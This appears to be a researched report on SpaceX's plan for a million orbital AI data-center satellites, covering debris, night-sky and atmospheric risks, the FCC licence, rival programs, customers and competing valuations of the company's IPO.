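About 14,000 working satellites were in orbit in early 2026, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX plans to launch one million satellites*. The European Space Agency's count of 16,910, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026), probably includes dead ones. A million more would multiply the number of working satellites by about 70, and SpaceX would own more than 99% of them.

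SpaceX told the FCC that its constellation would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. It got this figure by adding up the volumes of imaginary tubes, each 1 km wide, around the rings of satellites. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is a poor measure of the risk from debris, because a fragment on a different path doesn't stay in a tube and crosses the rings again and again.

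A rough estimate of how often one fragment would hit a satellite is:

hits per year = n × A × v × (seconds in a year)

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, A is the area each satellite presents to the fragment, and v is the fragment's speed relative to the satellites.

- SpaceX's example layout puts 494,632 satellites between 686 and 744 km, or one for every 74,000 cubic kilometers.
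- AI1 has about 710 square meters of solar panels and radiator. Seen from random directions, a flat surface presents half its area on average, so A is about 355 square meters.
- Objects in crossing orbits often meet at around 10 km a second.

The result is about 1.5 hits a year for each fragment that stays in this layer and is too small to track and avoid. Most would strike the solar panels, and a small fragment would usually make a hole without destroying the satellite. But each impact would release more small debris.

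Larger fragments could start a chain reaction in which pieces of a broken satellite hit other satellites and produce more pieces. This is known as Kessler syndrome, after the NASA scientist who described it in 1978. In 2009, a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided at an altitude of about 790 km, between the two main layers of SpaceX's example layout. The collision left around 2,000 pieces big enough to track.

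At 10 km a second, a fragment weighing a kilogram or two could shatter a satellite as light as AI1. Radar can usually track pieces that large, so a working satellite could move aside. SpaceX's ability to prevent a chain reaction of collisions therefore depends mostly on how many of its satellites can still steer.

SpaceX has an excellent record on dead satellites. In March, it had only one in orbit, out of more than 10,000 satellites. At the same rate, a million satellites would include about 100 dead ones. If 1% were dead, there would be 10,000, nearly as many as all the Starlink satellites in orbit today.

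The Starlink record may not apply to higher orbits, though. Starlink satellites fly low enough for thin air to pull a dead one down within a few years. Debris can stay in orbit for centuries at 800 km, and for a thousand years or more above 1,000 km. A dead AI1 would fall sooner than most satellites because its large panels catch more air, but dense fragments of it would not.

This is why the FCC's limit at 600 km matters. SpaceX also plans to put its first satellites in low orbits, to find any common design fault before sending thousands higher. It also proposes engines powerful enough for the whole mission and orbits that keep the rings a steady distance apart. These precautions are sensible, but when SpaceX wrote to the FCC, it was still calculating the risk from satellites that lose control.

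Launching the satellites adds another risk. A Starlink satellite spends one to three days on checks and then 15 to 17 days climbing to its working orbit, passing the height of the International Space Station on the way. If an AI1 satellite took as long, and SpaceX launched the 550 a day it would need to maintain the constellation, about 10,000 satellites would be climbing at any time. NASA asked for more details of the orbits and schedule so that it could plan around them, and SpaceX has promised to provide those details.

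### The night sky

Satellites shine by reflecting sunlight, so they are easiest to see after sunset and before sunrise, when the ground is dark but they are still in sunlight. Higher satellites stay lit for longer. One directly overhead at 550 km goes dark when the Sun is 23 degrees below the horizon. One at 1,000 km stays lit until the Sun is 30 degrees below, about half an hour later near the equator.

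Half of the satellites in SpaceX's example layout would be in Sun-synchronous rings close to the line between day and night. At sunset near the equator, those rings would pass almost overhead, with about 78,000 satellites above the horizon at once and 28,000 of them more than 30 degrees up. They would set about two hours after sunset and return two hours before dawn. In northern Europe, some would be above the horizon all night in summer.

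Whether people could see the satellites depends on their brightness, which astronomers measure in magnitudes. An object one magnitude higher is about 2.5 times fainter. In a very dark place, most people can see stars down to about magnitude 6. SpaceX aims to keep working satellites fainter than magnitude 7 by shading or tilting the panels and radiators.

If SpaceX succeeds in keeping the satellites faint, almost nobody would notice them without binoculars. If they turned out to be magnitude 5 or 6, visible satellites would far outnumber visible stars in the early evening. Keeping them faint is difficult because AI1 is so large and its panels can't tilt far from the Sun without losing power.

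Even magnitude 7 would be very bright for a large telescope. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can photograph objects of about magnitude 24, which are more than six million times fainter. Astronomers suggested magnitude 7 as a limit to keep satellite trails from causing the worst camera errors, but a satellite that bright still spoils the part of the picture it crosses. With 28,000 satellites high in the sky, few wide pictures taken at dusk would be free of trails. Astronomers use dusk to look for asteroids that approach from near the Sun.

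GeekRadar describes a picture from May 2019 in which more than 25 Starlink satellites crossed a telescope's view of a group of galaxies. The satellites were still close together because SpaceX had just launched them. Such tight groups are unusual now, but a company launching hundreds of satellites a day would always have new ones on their way up.

The satellites' heat may be harder to hide than their light. AI1's radiator would run at roughly 50°C, and a surface at that temperature glows most strongly at an infrared wavelength of about 9 micrometers. Infrared telescopes on the ground use that wavelength because the air is fairly transparent to it. SpaceX can't remove the glow because the satellite has to shed its heat. The company told the FCC that no accepted standard exists for such emissions and that it would work with the National Science Foundation to develop one.

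SpaceX answered the concern about stray radio signals more convincingly, because noise from backup radios wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of satellites.

None of the astronomers' groups seems reassured. *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026) reported that the AAS repeated its warnings a week after the decision. In July, European astronomers had asked the FCC to reject the plan, citing a European Southern Observatory study and warning of "devastating consequences for astronomy". Raw Story's *Astronomers denounce SpaceX's massive satellite plan* (2026) says the plan involves 1.7 million satellites, but SpaceX applied for only a million, so the larger number may include other companies' proposals.

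SpaceX says the FCC has no power to regulate brightness, and the FCC agrees that astronomy is outside its jurisdiction. The magnitude 7 goal therefore seems voluntary. SpaceX has good reasons to keep trying to meet it, since it works closely with NASA and the National Science Foundation, but astronomers would have little recourse if the company failed.

### Burning up in the atmosphere

When a satellite re-enters, friction with the air vaporizes much of it. Its aluminum turns into tiny particles of aluminum oxide, which can drift in the upper atmosphere for years.

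In 2025, Christopher Maloney and colleagues, atmospheric scientists in Colorado, simulated 10,000 metric tons of these particles entering the atmosphere every year. In the simulation, temperatures in parts of the middle and upper atmosphere changed by up to 1.5°C, and the winds that circle the South Pole in winter weakened. Those winds affect the ozone layer, so changes to them could have effects on the ground.

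Aluminum oxide weighs almost twice as much as the aluminum in it, so about 5,300 metric tons of aluminum would produce that much. The table is based on an assumed weight of 1.7 tons and lifespan of five years for each satellite.

| Satellites in orbit | Re-entering each year | Mass re-entering each year | Share that must vaporize as aluminum to match the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 34,000 metric tons | 16% |
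| 500,000 | 100,000 | 170,000 metric tons | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 340,000 metric tons | 1.6% |

Satellites usually contain a lot of aluminum, so a tenth of the constellation could reach the simulated amount. The full constellation could exceed it many times over. It would also bring down about 20 times as much material as the meteoroids and space dust that reach the Earth each year, which NASA estimates at about 44 metric tons a day.

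Nobody knows how harmful that would be. The simulation covered a much smaller amount, and the effects may not grow in proportion. SpaceX concedes there are gaps in the science. It has offered to time some re-entries so researchers can measure them, and to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum while it checks for effects.

Starting small is the most useful of these offers, but SpaceX hasn't named a level of pollution at which it would stop. The FCC's deadlines also pressure SpaceX to expand, because it could lose its licence if it isn't operating 100,000 satellites by late 2035.

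SpaceX would also like to send some of the higher satellites into orbit around the Sun. That would keep them out of the atmosphere, but it takes a lot of propellant. A satellite at 1,000 km has to slow down by only about 0.26 km a second to fall into the atmosphere. To escape the Earth, it has to speed up by at least 3 km a second, about 12 times as much. Parking dead satellites in another orbit around the Earth would take less propellant, but they would remain a collision risk. The FCC hasn't approved either option.

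SpaceX argues that orbital data centers are still the cleanest way to supply AI with computing. It has a strong case on carbon dioxide. Running 100 GW of data centers on natural gas would release roughly 350 million metric tons a year. A Starship burns about a thousand tons of methane per launch, so the 3,400 flights a year needed to maintain a million satellites would release only about 10 million tons. Making the satellites and fuel would add to that, but probably not enough to bring the total up to that of natural gas.

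The satellites compare less favorably with solar power on the ground, which also avoids most of the carbon dioxide and puts no metal in the upper atmosphere.

### Could anyone overturn the licence?

In early December, opponents in the US and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the decision, according to *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026). Because the FCC's Space Bureau issued the licence on behalf of the commission, opponents would normally have 30 days to ask the commissioners for a review, which they must do before going to court.

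The opponents are unlikely to win at the FCC, since Carr celebrated the approval as a "historic first". A court might be more receptive, but the earlier Starlink ruling favors SpaceX. Their best new argument may be the size of the plan, because effects that were minor for a few thousand satellites could be serious for a million.

Other countries cannot veto the plan, because under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 each country authorizes and supervises its own companies in space, and no country owns an orbit. The US might have to pay for damage if an American satellite were at fault in a collision, but fault would be difficult to prove. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, coordinates countries' use of radio frequencies, but SpaceX's satellites would rely mainly on lasers.

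Countries have some influence through Starlink, which would carry nearly all of the satellites' traffic and needs each government's permission to operate in its territory. A government could grant permission only if SpaceX limits the satellites' brightness or debris, but it would risk losing internet service that its citizens use.

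## Which technology leaders back the idea, and which doubt it?

Most technology executives who have spoken about orbital data centers expect them to work eventually, but their forecasts for when the satellites could compete with data centers on the ground range from about 2028 to the 2040s. Their companies have asked to launch more than a million of these satellites but have flown only a few, and no AI company seems to have agreed to buy computing in orbit.

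| Person | Position | Date | Main reason | Business interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos | Cheaper than the ground within a couple of decades | October 2025 | Constant sunlight | Owns the rocket company Blue Origin; founded Amazon |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | A normal way to build data centers in about ten years | November 2025 | More solar energy | Google has its own satellite project and owns SpaceX shares |
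| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Nvidia will build data centers in space | March 2026 | Growing demand for AI | Sells the chips |
| Philip Johnston, Starcloud | Takes "a huge burden off Earth's resources" | June 2026 | Solar energy, no cooling water | Runs an orbital data center startup |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Not in the next few years, but "someday" | February 2026 | Launch costs and repairs | Competes with xAI; uses data centers on the ground |
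| Matt Garman, Amazon's cloud business | "Highly unlikely" to make economic sense within a decade or two | November 2026 | Rockets are too expensive and fly too rarely | Sells computing on the ground |

### Can it work at all?

None of these executives argues that data centers in space are impossible. Altman was the harshest critic. At an Indian Express event in February, he called the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions but added, "It will make sense someday," according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*.

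The supporters admit there are engineering problems. Huang said Nvidia needed new ways to cool its chips in space (TechBriefly, 2026). In June, Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) found that experts considered the idea harder than its promoters suggest but "increasingly doable".

Kathleen Curlee, who studies the US space economy at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) in February that the idea was "technologically not feasible at the moment" and that she didn't believe forecasts of 2030 or 2035.

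People use the same name for small computers in orbit and enormous ones, which causes some of the confusion. In 2022, Axiom Space put an Amazon computer on the International Space Station and used it for what *Nvidia launches major space computing plan as Huang testifies to Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes as the first commercial AI inference in orbit. Nvidia now promotes its space computers partly for analyzing satellite images in orbit, so that emergency workers can get results sooner after a disaster. That could be a good business even if chatbots never run in space, so support for it is weak evidence for the million-satellite plan.

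### Can it pay, and when?

Garman gave his opinion on a podcast in November, according to *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026). His objection is about launches, and many supporters agree that launches are an obstacle. Founders of orbital startups and Google engineers say the satellites won't matter much until rockets are far cheaper and companies can mass-produce powerful satellites at low cost, according to *Альтман і Маск полаялися в соцмережах через космічні ЦОДи* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

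Garman could be right about Amazon and wrong about SpaceX, which would pay much less for its own launches than its customers do.

Supporters and doubters also disagree less about timing than they seem to. Pichai's ten-year forecast runs to about 2035. Karen Howard of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, told Giella that large orbital data centers would arrive in the mid-2030s. Bezos expected gigawatt-scale ones between about 2035 and 2045. Garman seems to be on the opposite side from Bezos, but he doubts that they will be practical before 2036 to 2046, a range that overlaps with Bezos's.

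Musk is the outlier, since he expects orbit to be the cheapest place for AI by 2028 or early 2029.

The Innovation for Cool Earth Forum, a climate technology conference, concluded that the technology for AI data-center satellites is years away, not decades. But it calculated that meeting a tenth of the AI demand expected in 2030 with satellites would require at least 700 Starship-sized launches a year. It also thought companies might accept losses at first to gain experience, so early launches wouldn't prove that the business is profitable.

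### Did anyone change their mind after April?

None of the executives in the table has clearly changed position since SpaceX filed for its IPO. Altman repeated his criticism in July, a month after the shares began trading. After Musk accused him on social media of fraud, Altman replied that Musk was the one selling investors on space data centers in the near future. Garman was already doubtful in February, when he said there weren't enough rockets to launch a million satellites.

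Huang's commitment began before the filing and has grown since. In March, he said that Nvidia would "also build data centers in space", and the company promised a space version of its Vera Rubin computer for 2027, according to Network World. In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the first Starmind satellite would use a version of its 72-GPU rack. Nvidia unveiled the hardware, Kyber Galaxy, on December 1.

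The startup Cowboy Space changed its plans the most. Its founder, Baiju Bhatt, who also co-founded the stock-trading app Robinhood, originally wanted to collect solar power in orbit and send it to Earth by laser. In December 2025, the company also announced an orbital data center. In May 2026, it made data centers its main business and changed its name from Aetherflux. SpaceX's filing can't have started this change, but excitement about the IPO may have helped the startup raise money.

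### What the executives are selling

Most of these opinions match the speaker's business interests. People who sell rockets or satellites tend to support the idea. Among the doubters, Garman sells computing on the ground and Altman competes with xAI. Musk was also suing OpenAI, as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) noted in May.

Nvidia earns money wherever its chips run, but orbital data centers would let it sell more if a shortage of power on the ground limits how many chips customers can use. Satellites also need extra chips to replace those that fail. Nvidia also owned about $21 billion of SpaceX shares, according to iTiger, an investor news feed citing an August 14 filing. Such filings give holdings at the end of the previous quarter, and SpaceX's share price fell sharply over the summer, so the stake was probably worth much less by the filing date.

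Statements that don't help the speaker's business are more informative. Google has a large cloud business on the ground, but Pichai still expects data centers in space to become normal. Altman could have ruled the idea out for good, but he didn't. Startup founders who need investors' money admit that today's rockets are too expensive. These statements support the view that orbital computing is possible but depends on cheap, frequent launches. They don't help much in predicting when it will happen, because none of these people can know how quickly Starship will improve.

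People with less to sell are cautious too. Howard and Curlee, who don't work for companies that sell computing or launches, both expect a longer wait than Musk does. Ariel Ekblaw, who runs the Aurelia Institute, a space architecture group, said that data centers in orbit are "not a slam dunk" but that the problems can be solved. One reason she gave was how much Musk and Bezos plan to spend on them. Their money may well solve engineering problems, but it can't guarantee that customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

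### What rivals have filed, funded and flown

| Program | Planned size | Main date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 satellites | Applied January 2026 | Licensed with conditions; none launched |
| Starcloud | Up to 88,000 satellites | Applied February 2026 | One test satellite launched in 2025; next one planned for 2027 |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 satellites | Applied 2026 | None launched; no timeline |
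| Cowboy Space | Up to 20,000 satellites | Application became public in May 2026 | One test satellite launched; its own rocket planned for December 2028 |
| Google, Project Suncatcher | 81 satellites in its example design | Announced November 2025 | One test satellite launched; two more planned for 2027 |
| Axiom Space | Kilowatts at first, megawatts later | First test in 2022 | First orbital data centers launched in 2026 |
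| Nvidia, Kyber Galaxy | 72 GPUs per system | Unveiled December 2026 | First launch planned for 2027, with SpaceX |
| China, Three-Body Computing Constellation | 2,800 satellites | First launch May 2025 | First 12 satellites launched |
| China, larger constellation | About 200,000 satellites | Announced January 2026 | Planned |

The applications by Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space add up to about 160,000 satellites, less than a sixth of SpaceX's. The three companies have launched two test satellites between them. Starcloud has about 35 employees and has applied for roughly 90,000 satellites. All four companies, including SpaceX, lost little by applying for more satellites than they may ever build.

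Starcloud has nevertheless raised large sums. It raised $170 million in March at a valuation of $1.1 billion. In August it raised another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to Jewett (2026), in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*. Nvidia invested $25 million. Cowboy Space raised $275 million in May at a valuation of $2 billion.

Starcloud and Cowboy Space have together raised about $785 million. SpaceX's AI segment spent 20 times that on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If a gigawatt in orbit costs $46 billion, which assumes much cheaper launches than today's, $785 million would pay for about 17 megawatts, less than 2% of the power Colossus II can draw. The startups have enough money for tests and small fleets, but not for tens of thousands of satellites.

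Cowboy Space wants to get around the shortage of rockets by building its own. Each rocket's upper stage would stay in orbit and become a data center of about a megawatt, with five racks of GPUs, so the rocket wouldn't need to release a separate satellite. Twenty thousand of these would provide about 20 GW, a sixth of Starmind's planned power. The company's first satellite, which a SpaceX Falcon 9 launched on October 1, is a test of sending power to the ground by laser, the company's original idea.

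Google may also rely on SpaceX to launch its orbital data centers. The two companies were discussing a deal in May, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bisnow's *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX could therefore profit from orbital computing even if a competitor builds better satellites.

Blue Origin is the rival best placed to avoid this dependence, because it has its own large rocket. It also sounds less ambitious than Musk. It told the FCC that orbital data centers would "be a complement to terrestrial infrastructure", which leaves plenty of work for Amazon's data centers on the ground.

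The companies will also compete for orbits. Starcloud applied for Sun-synchronous orbits roughly 600 to 850 km up, according to Particle News, and Cowboy Space wants 700 to 1,000 km. Both ranges overlap SpaceX's planned orbits.

China has fewer well-known spokesmen for the idea but was early to launch. The 12 Three-Body satellites process data in orbit and exchange it by laser, though they are much less powerful than AI1 would be. The larger constellation is also meant to process data in orbit, among other uses. w.media's *Space, the new data center frontier* lists another Chinese program, Orbital Chenguang, along with Madari Space in the United Arab Emirates and the Indian company NeevCloud.

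SpaceX's own first launch may have slipped. In June, Tech Times reported that SpaceX would launch two prototypes in early 2027. In August, Musk said that its first satellites with Nvidia chips would fly in the fourth quarter of that year, according to Outlook Business. SpaceX could still fly prototypes with other hardware first, but it has made an exclusive commitment to Nvidia for its computers in space, according to *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026).

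### Has anyone agreed to buy computing in orbit?

Anthropic has come closest among the AI companies to backing the idea. When it rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in May, it also "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX to develop "multiple gigawatts" of computing in orbit. Two gigawatts would take about 17,000 AI1 satellites.

Expressing interest doesn't oblige Anthropic to buy anything. The same announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, is much more specific about the company's agreements for computing on the ground. Amazon is to supply up to 5 GW, including nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, and Google and Broadcom are to supply another 5 GW, starting in 2027. Anthropic gave no price, date or exact amount for orbital computing. In *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) said the benefits of orbital computing depend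 on solving the "engineering challenges".

Anthropic also had a good business reason to express interest in the satellites. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at an 80-fold rate, which left it short of computing power. SpaceX could supply more than 220,000 GPUs within a month. Expressing interest cost Anthropic nothing and may have helped it get those GPUs.

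Anthropic has since become SpaceX's largest customer, supplying 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026). That is about $5 billion, more than the $3.75 billion a quarter in the May contract, so Anthropic has probably rented more of SpaceX's ground-based computers since then. In September, SpaceX announced a deal with an unnamed customer, also for computing on the ground, worth $1.11 billion a month from December 1, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

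In other agreements, too, no AI company is buying computing in orbit. Crusoe, a cloud computing company, agreed in 2025 to put its service on a Starcloud satellite and sell a limited amount of GPU time from early 2027, but it would be reselling the computing and would still need to find customers. The US weather agency NOAA has agreed to study with Cowboy Space whether processing weather data in orbit saves time, but Cowboy Space is paying for the satellite. Arkolith's *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit* pointed out that Nvidia named no customers for the Starmind satellites when it announced its role in the project in August.

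SpaceX may not need an outside buyer at first, since xAI could run Grok on the satellites. That would test the hardware, but it would be a poor test of demand because SpaceX would be its own customer.

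## Was SpaceX worth $1.77 trillion?

SpaceX was probably worth less than $1.77 trillion in June 2026, judging by two detailed valuations from people who weren't selling the shares. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $100 a share. Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued it at $63 a share. The banks that had just sold the shares at $135 soon told clients to expect about $225.

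The estimates differ so much because SpaceX's revenue was only $18.7 billion in 2025. Most of its value had to come from businesses that were still small or didn't exist yet.

### Valuing a business that doesn't exist yet

A company is worth the cash it will eventually produce for its owners. To value a young company with several businesses, an analyst estimates the size of each business's market, the share it will win, its profit margin and how much it must spend to grow.

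The analyst then discounts later income, because money that arrives in 20 years is worth less than money today:

value today = future cash ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here t is the number of years until the cash arrives, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return investors want for taking the risk. Damodaran starts with 8.37% and Morningstar uses 9.3%. $100 due in 20 years is worth $20 today at Damodaran's starting rate and $17 at Morningstar's. A difference of less than one percentage point in the rate therefore lowers the value of profits 20 years away by about 16%.

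If a business will either succeed or fail, a single forecast doesn't show both outcomes. An analyst can instead value each outcome, multiply each value by its probability and add up the results. A project with a 10% chance of being worth $500 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing adds $50 billion to the company's value.

### Damodaran's $1.3 trillion

Damodaran first valued SpaceX in April, when he used leaked figures to put the business at $1.22 trillion in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*. After reading the prospectus, he raised his estimate to $1.3 trillion in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026). His value for the business hardly changed, and most of the increase came from adding the $75 billion SpaceX was about to raise.

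The table shows his forecasts for 2036. The profits are his revenues multiplied by his margins, and the row for new businesses uses his April figures.

| Business | Revenue | Operating margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets (70% of the market) | $70 billion | 45% | $32 billion |
| Starlink (75% of the satellite internet market) | $120 billion | 60% | $72 billion |
| AI | $160 billion | 25% | $40 billion |
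| Possible new businesses | $50 billion | 30% | $15 billion |
| Total | $400 billion | 40% | $159 billion |

After reading the prospectus, Damodaran doubled his forecast of AI revenue, but he also cut the AI profit margin from 45% to 25% because of competition and high costs. In his forecast, AI therefore provides only a quarter of the profit, and Starlink provides nearly half. He expects the AI revenue to come mostly from selling AI products to businesses, so his forecast doesn't depend much on the data-center satellites.

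Damodaran also ran his April model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median value was $1.29 trillion. Some runs gave values of $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion, but he thought a buyer at those prices would have little or nothing left to gain.

### Morningstar's three scenarios

Morningstar's first estimate, in *When Unicorns Fly*, was $780 billion, excluding the money from the IPO. Quartz (2026) reported that $611 billion of this was for rockets and Starlink and $170 billion for AI. On June 8, Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, included the IPO money and valued SpaceX at $63 a share, or about $830 billion.

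| | No Go | Minimum viable product | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital data centers | SpaceX gives up around 2028 | Work, with limits | Cheaper than the ground |
| Satellites in 2035 | None | 48,000 | 59,000 |
| Computing in orbit in 2035 | None | 2.4 GW | 11.6 GW |
| AI revenue in 2035 | $8 billion | $75 billion | $253 billion |
| Value per share | $41 | $70 | $154 |
| Probability | 43% | 50% | 7% |

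Multiplying each value by its probability gives:

(0.43 × $41) + (0.50 × $70) + (0.07 × $154) = $63

The Moonshot would make SpaceX worth $1.97 trillion. Its satellite figures are not quite consistent, since 59,000 satellites at the stated 100 kilowatts each would supply only 5.9 gigawatts. The model may assume that later satellites are more powerful.

Morningstar's best case also has far fewer satellites than the 100,000 that the FCC now wants operating by November 2035, so SpaceX could be a huge commercial success and still need the FCC to relax its deadline.

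The outcome could be worse than the No Go scenario, because all three scenarios assume that Starship makes 340 flights in 2035 and that SpaceX reuses 85% of the hardware. If Starship fell well short of that, Starlink would suffer too.

Morningstar gave no value to cities on Mars, lunar factories or chip-making. In *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued*, it described the $72 difference between its estimate and the IPO price as an "option premium" that investors were paying for such projects.

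### What did $135 imply about orbital computing?

Morningstar's scenarios can also show how confident a buyer at $135 had to be. Suppose the three values per share are right, but the Moonshot has a different probability, p. If the other two scenarios keep their relative odds of 50 to 43, their average value is $56.60. The value of a share is then:

$56.60 + ($97.40 × p)

| Probability of the Moonshot | Value per share |
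|---|---|
| 7% (Morningstar's estimate) | $63 |
| 25% | $81 |
| 50% | $105 |
| 75% | $130 |
| 80% | $135 |
| 100% | $154 |

On these assumptions, the IPO price implied about an 80% chance of the Moonshot. Owens and colleagues got 77% by ruling out the No Go scenario. If SpaceX had to give up on orbital computing whenever the Moonshot failed, the implied chance would be 83%.

A probability near 80% is hard to defend. The Moonshot requires computing to be cheaper in orbit than on the ground, and published cost forecasts disagree on whether that will happen even with cheap launches. It also has to happen on schedule. If the whole AI business ran two years behind Morningstar's forecast, discounting would reduce the Moonshot's value from $154 to about $136 a share, even if success were certain.

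The calculation depends heavily on what the rest of SpaceX is worth, though. Morningstar valued rockets and Starlink at $40 a share, and a higher value would quickly lower the required probability.

| Value of rockets and Starlink, per share | Probability of the Moonshot implied by $135 |
|---|---|
| $40 (Morningstar) | 80% |
| $60 | 60% |
| $80 | 39% |
| $115 (PitchBook) | 4% |

PitchBook's *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026) values rockets and Starlink at $1.5 trillion. This valuation is surprising because Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, used PitchBook's research to forecast the same businesses.

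The estimates differ mostly because of their methods. Granda used the price-to-sales multiples of similar companies, adjusted for growth, and chose one near the top of the range because Starlink is unusually profitable. The median multiple would value rockets and Starlink at $482 billion, or about $37 a share, which is close to Morningstar's figure. An above-median multiple is probably reasonable for Starlink, but this choice triples its value and almost removes the need for orbital data centers to justify the valuation.

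Analysts drew opposite conclusions from similar prices. In August, Morgan Stanley's Adam Jonas argued that investors were treating SpaceX's AI business as almost worthless, according to The Motley Fool's *Analyst to SpaceX Investors* (2026). Morningstar still thought the shares were far too expensive.

### The banks' revenue forecasts

Banks gave investors much higher forecasts before the IPO. These became public through newspaper reports, and Goldman Sachs declined to comment on its figures.

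| Bank | Year | Total revenue | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2030 | $474 billion | $322 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | 2030 | about $330 billion | about $190 billion |
| Evercore ISI | 2031 | more than $1 trillion | about $755 billion |

The American Bazaar (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported the Goldman forecast, which the bank had shared with a prospective investor. Zawya reported Morgan Stanley's forecast, which reached $3.4 trillion by 2040, and Outlook Business reported Evercore's.

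Goldman expected SpaceX to have more revenue in 2030 than Damodaran expected in 2036. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs Predicts SpaceX Revenue Will Surge 100X By 2030* (2026) overstates Goldman's forecast in its headline, because only AI revenue would grow a hundredfold. Total revenue would grow about 25-fold, which still means nearly doubling every year for five years.

Goldman forecasts that SpaceX's AI revenue will reach $34.5 billion in 2027, then more than double in each of the next three years, to $322 billion in 2030. SpaceX hopes to be launching satellites in bulk during those three years, but it might reach the forecast without them. Anthropic pays SpaceX roughly $30 billion a year per gigawatt, and at that rate $322 billion would take about 11 GW. SpaceX's finance chief was aiming for 5 to 10 GW on the ground by 2027.

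Revenue is only a first step towards a valuation. Owens and colleagues worked backwards from the IPO price to find the profit that would justify it. For investors to earn 9.3% a year, SpaceX would need to be worth about $4.3 trillion by 2035. If shares then sold for 30 times earnings, it would need an operating profit of $189 billion, 50 times the combined operating profit of its rocket and Starlink businesses in 2025.

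### Chanos and Burry

Two days before SpaceX listed, the short seller Jim Chanos said "hopes and dreams" were driving the offering and that no reasonable assumptions about the next five years supported the price, Sen and Biswas reported for Reuters. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Chanos is best known for betting against Enron before it collapsed.

Chanos also criticized the business of renting out AI computers, which he had already called "basically a commodity business" in Tiger Brokers' *This famed short-seller explains why he's doubling down on his bet against data centers*. Companies buy the same Nvidia chips and rent them to the same few customers, so they can't charge more than their competitors, and the chips quickly lose value. He thinks such companies earn only a few percent a year on their investment and should be valued like equipment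 lessors.

SpaceX's current rents look much better than that. By Epoch AI's cost estimate, the computers Anthropic rents should cost a little over $4 billion a year to own and run, and Anthropic pays $15 billion. Those figures are rough, but the gap is large. Chanos's argument is stronger for the years after the chip and power shortages end, when SpaceX's customers may leave. Morningstar's Moonshot already assumes that SpaceX will earn about a third less per gigawatt in 2035 than Anthropic pays now.

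Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, saw nothing in SpaceX's S-1 filing to suggest the company was worth even $1 trillion. He also expected computing power to become a commodity, according to Shopifreaks' *“Big Short” investor Michael Burry says neither SpaceX nor Anthropic is worth $1 trillion* (2026).

Chanos was wary when an interviewer asked whether he would bet against SpaceX shares. Short sellers had lost $27 billion betting against Tesla since 2021. Burry said he was tempted to bet against SpaceX, Fortune (2026) reported, but he took no position, according to Asianet Newsable. Damodaran wouldn't bet against the shares either, because the market's mood can push a price further from its value before it comes back.

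### The case for paying more

Supporters of the valuation point first to Starlink, whose subscribers doubled in a year and whose revenue grew 67% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX Earnings*. Before the listing, Axios' *The bull and bear cases for SpaceX* (2026) described how Starlink could expand into mobile phone service, either replacing phone companies or supplying their networks. However, Damodaran noted that monthly revenue per subscriber had fallen from $99 in 2024 to $66 in early 2026, so Starlink has to add customers quickly just to keep its revenue steady.

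The computing contracts are the other main argument for the valuation. Fortune (2026) suggested that they helped explain it, since Mars and orbital data centers were probably years away. Granda estimated that SpaceX could earn close to $60 billion a year if it rented out all 1.5 GW it planned to build. He still considered this part of the valuation fragile, because it depends on the computing shortage lasting and customers staying.

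So far, sales are running ahead of Granda's forecast of $37.5 billion in revenue for 2026. SpaceX took in about $27 billion in the first nine months and would finish the year near $42 billion if the fourth quarter matched the third. That is evidence for the supporters, though Morningstar still valued the shares at $62 in August, after seeing revenue nearly double in the second quarter.

Granda also checked how often SpaceX does what it promises. Of the 41 past commitments he found with a clear outcome, SpaceX had met 66%, but only 17% on time. The late ones took an average of 2.2 extra years.

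| Type of commitment | Met | Missed or cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Building rockets | 6 | 0 |
| Flying astronauts | 5 | 0 |
| Starlink | 7 | 3 |
| How often rockets fly | 1 | 3 |
| Developing Starship | 1 | 4 |
| Mars | 0 | 3 |

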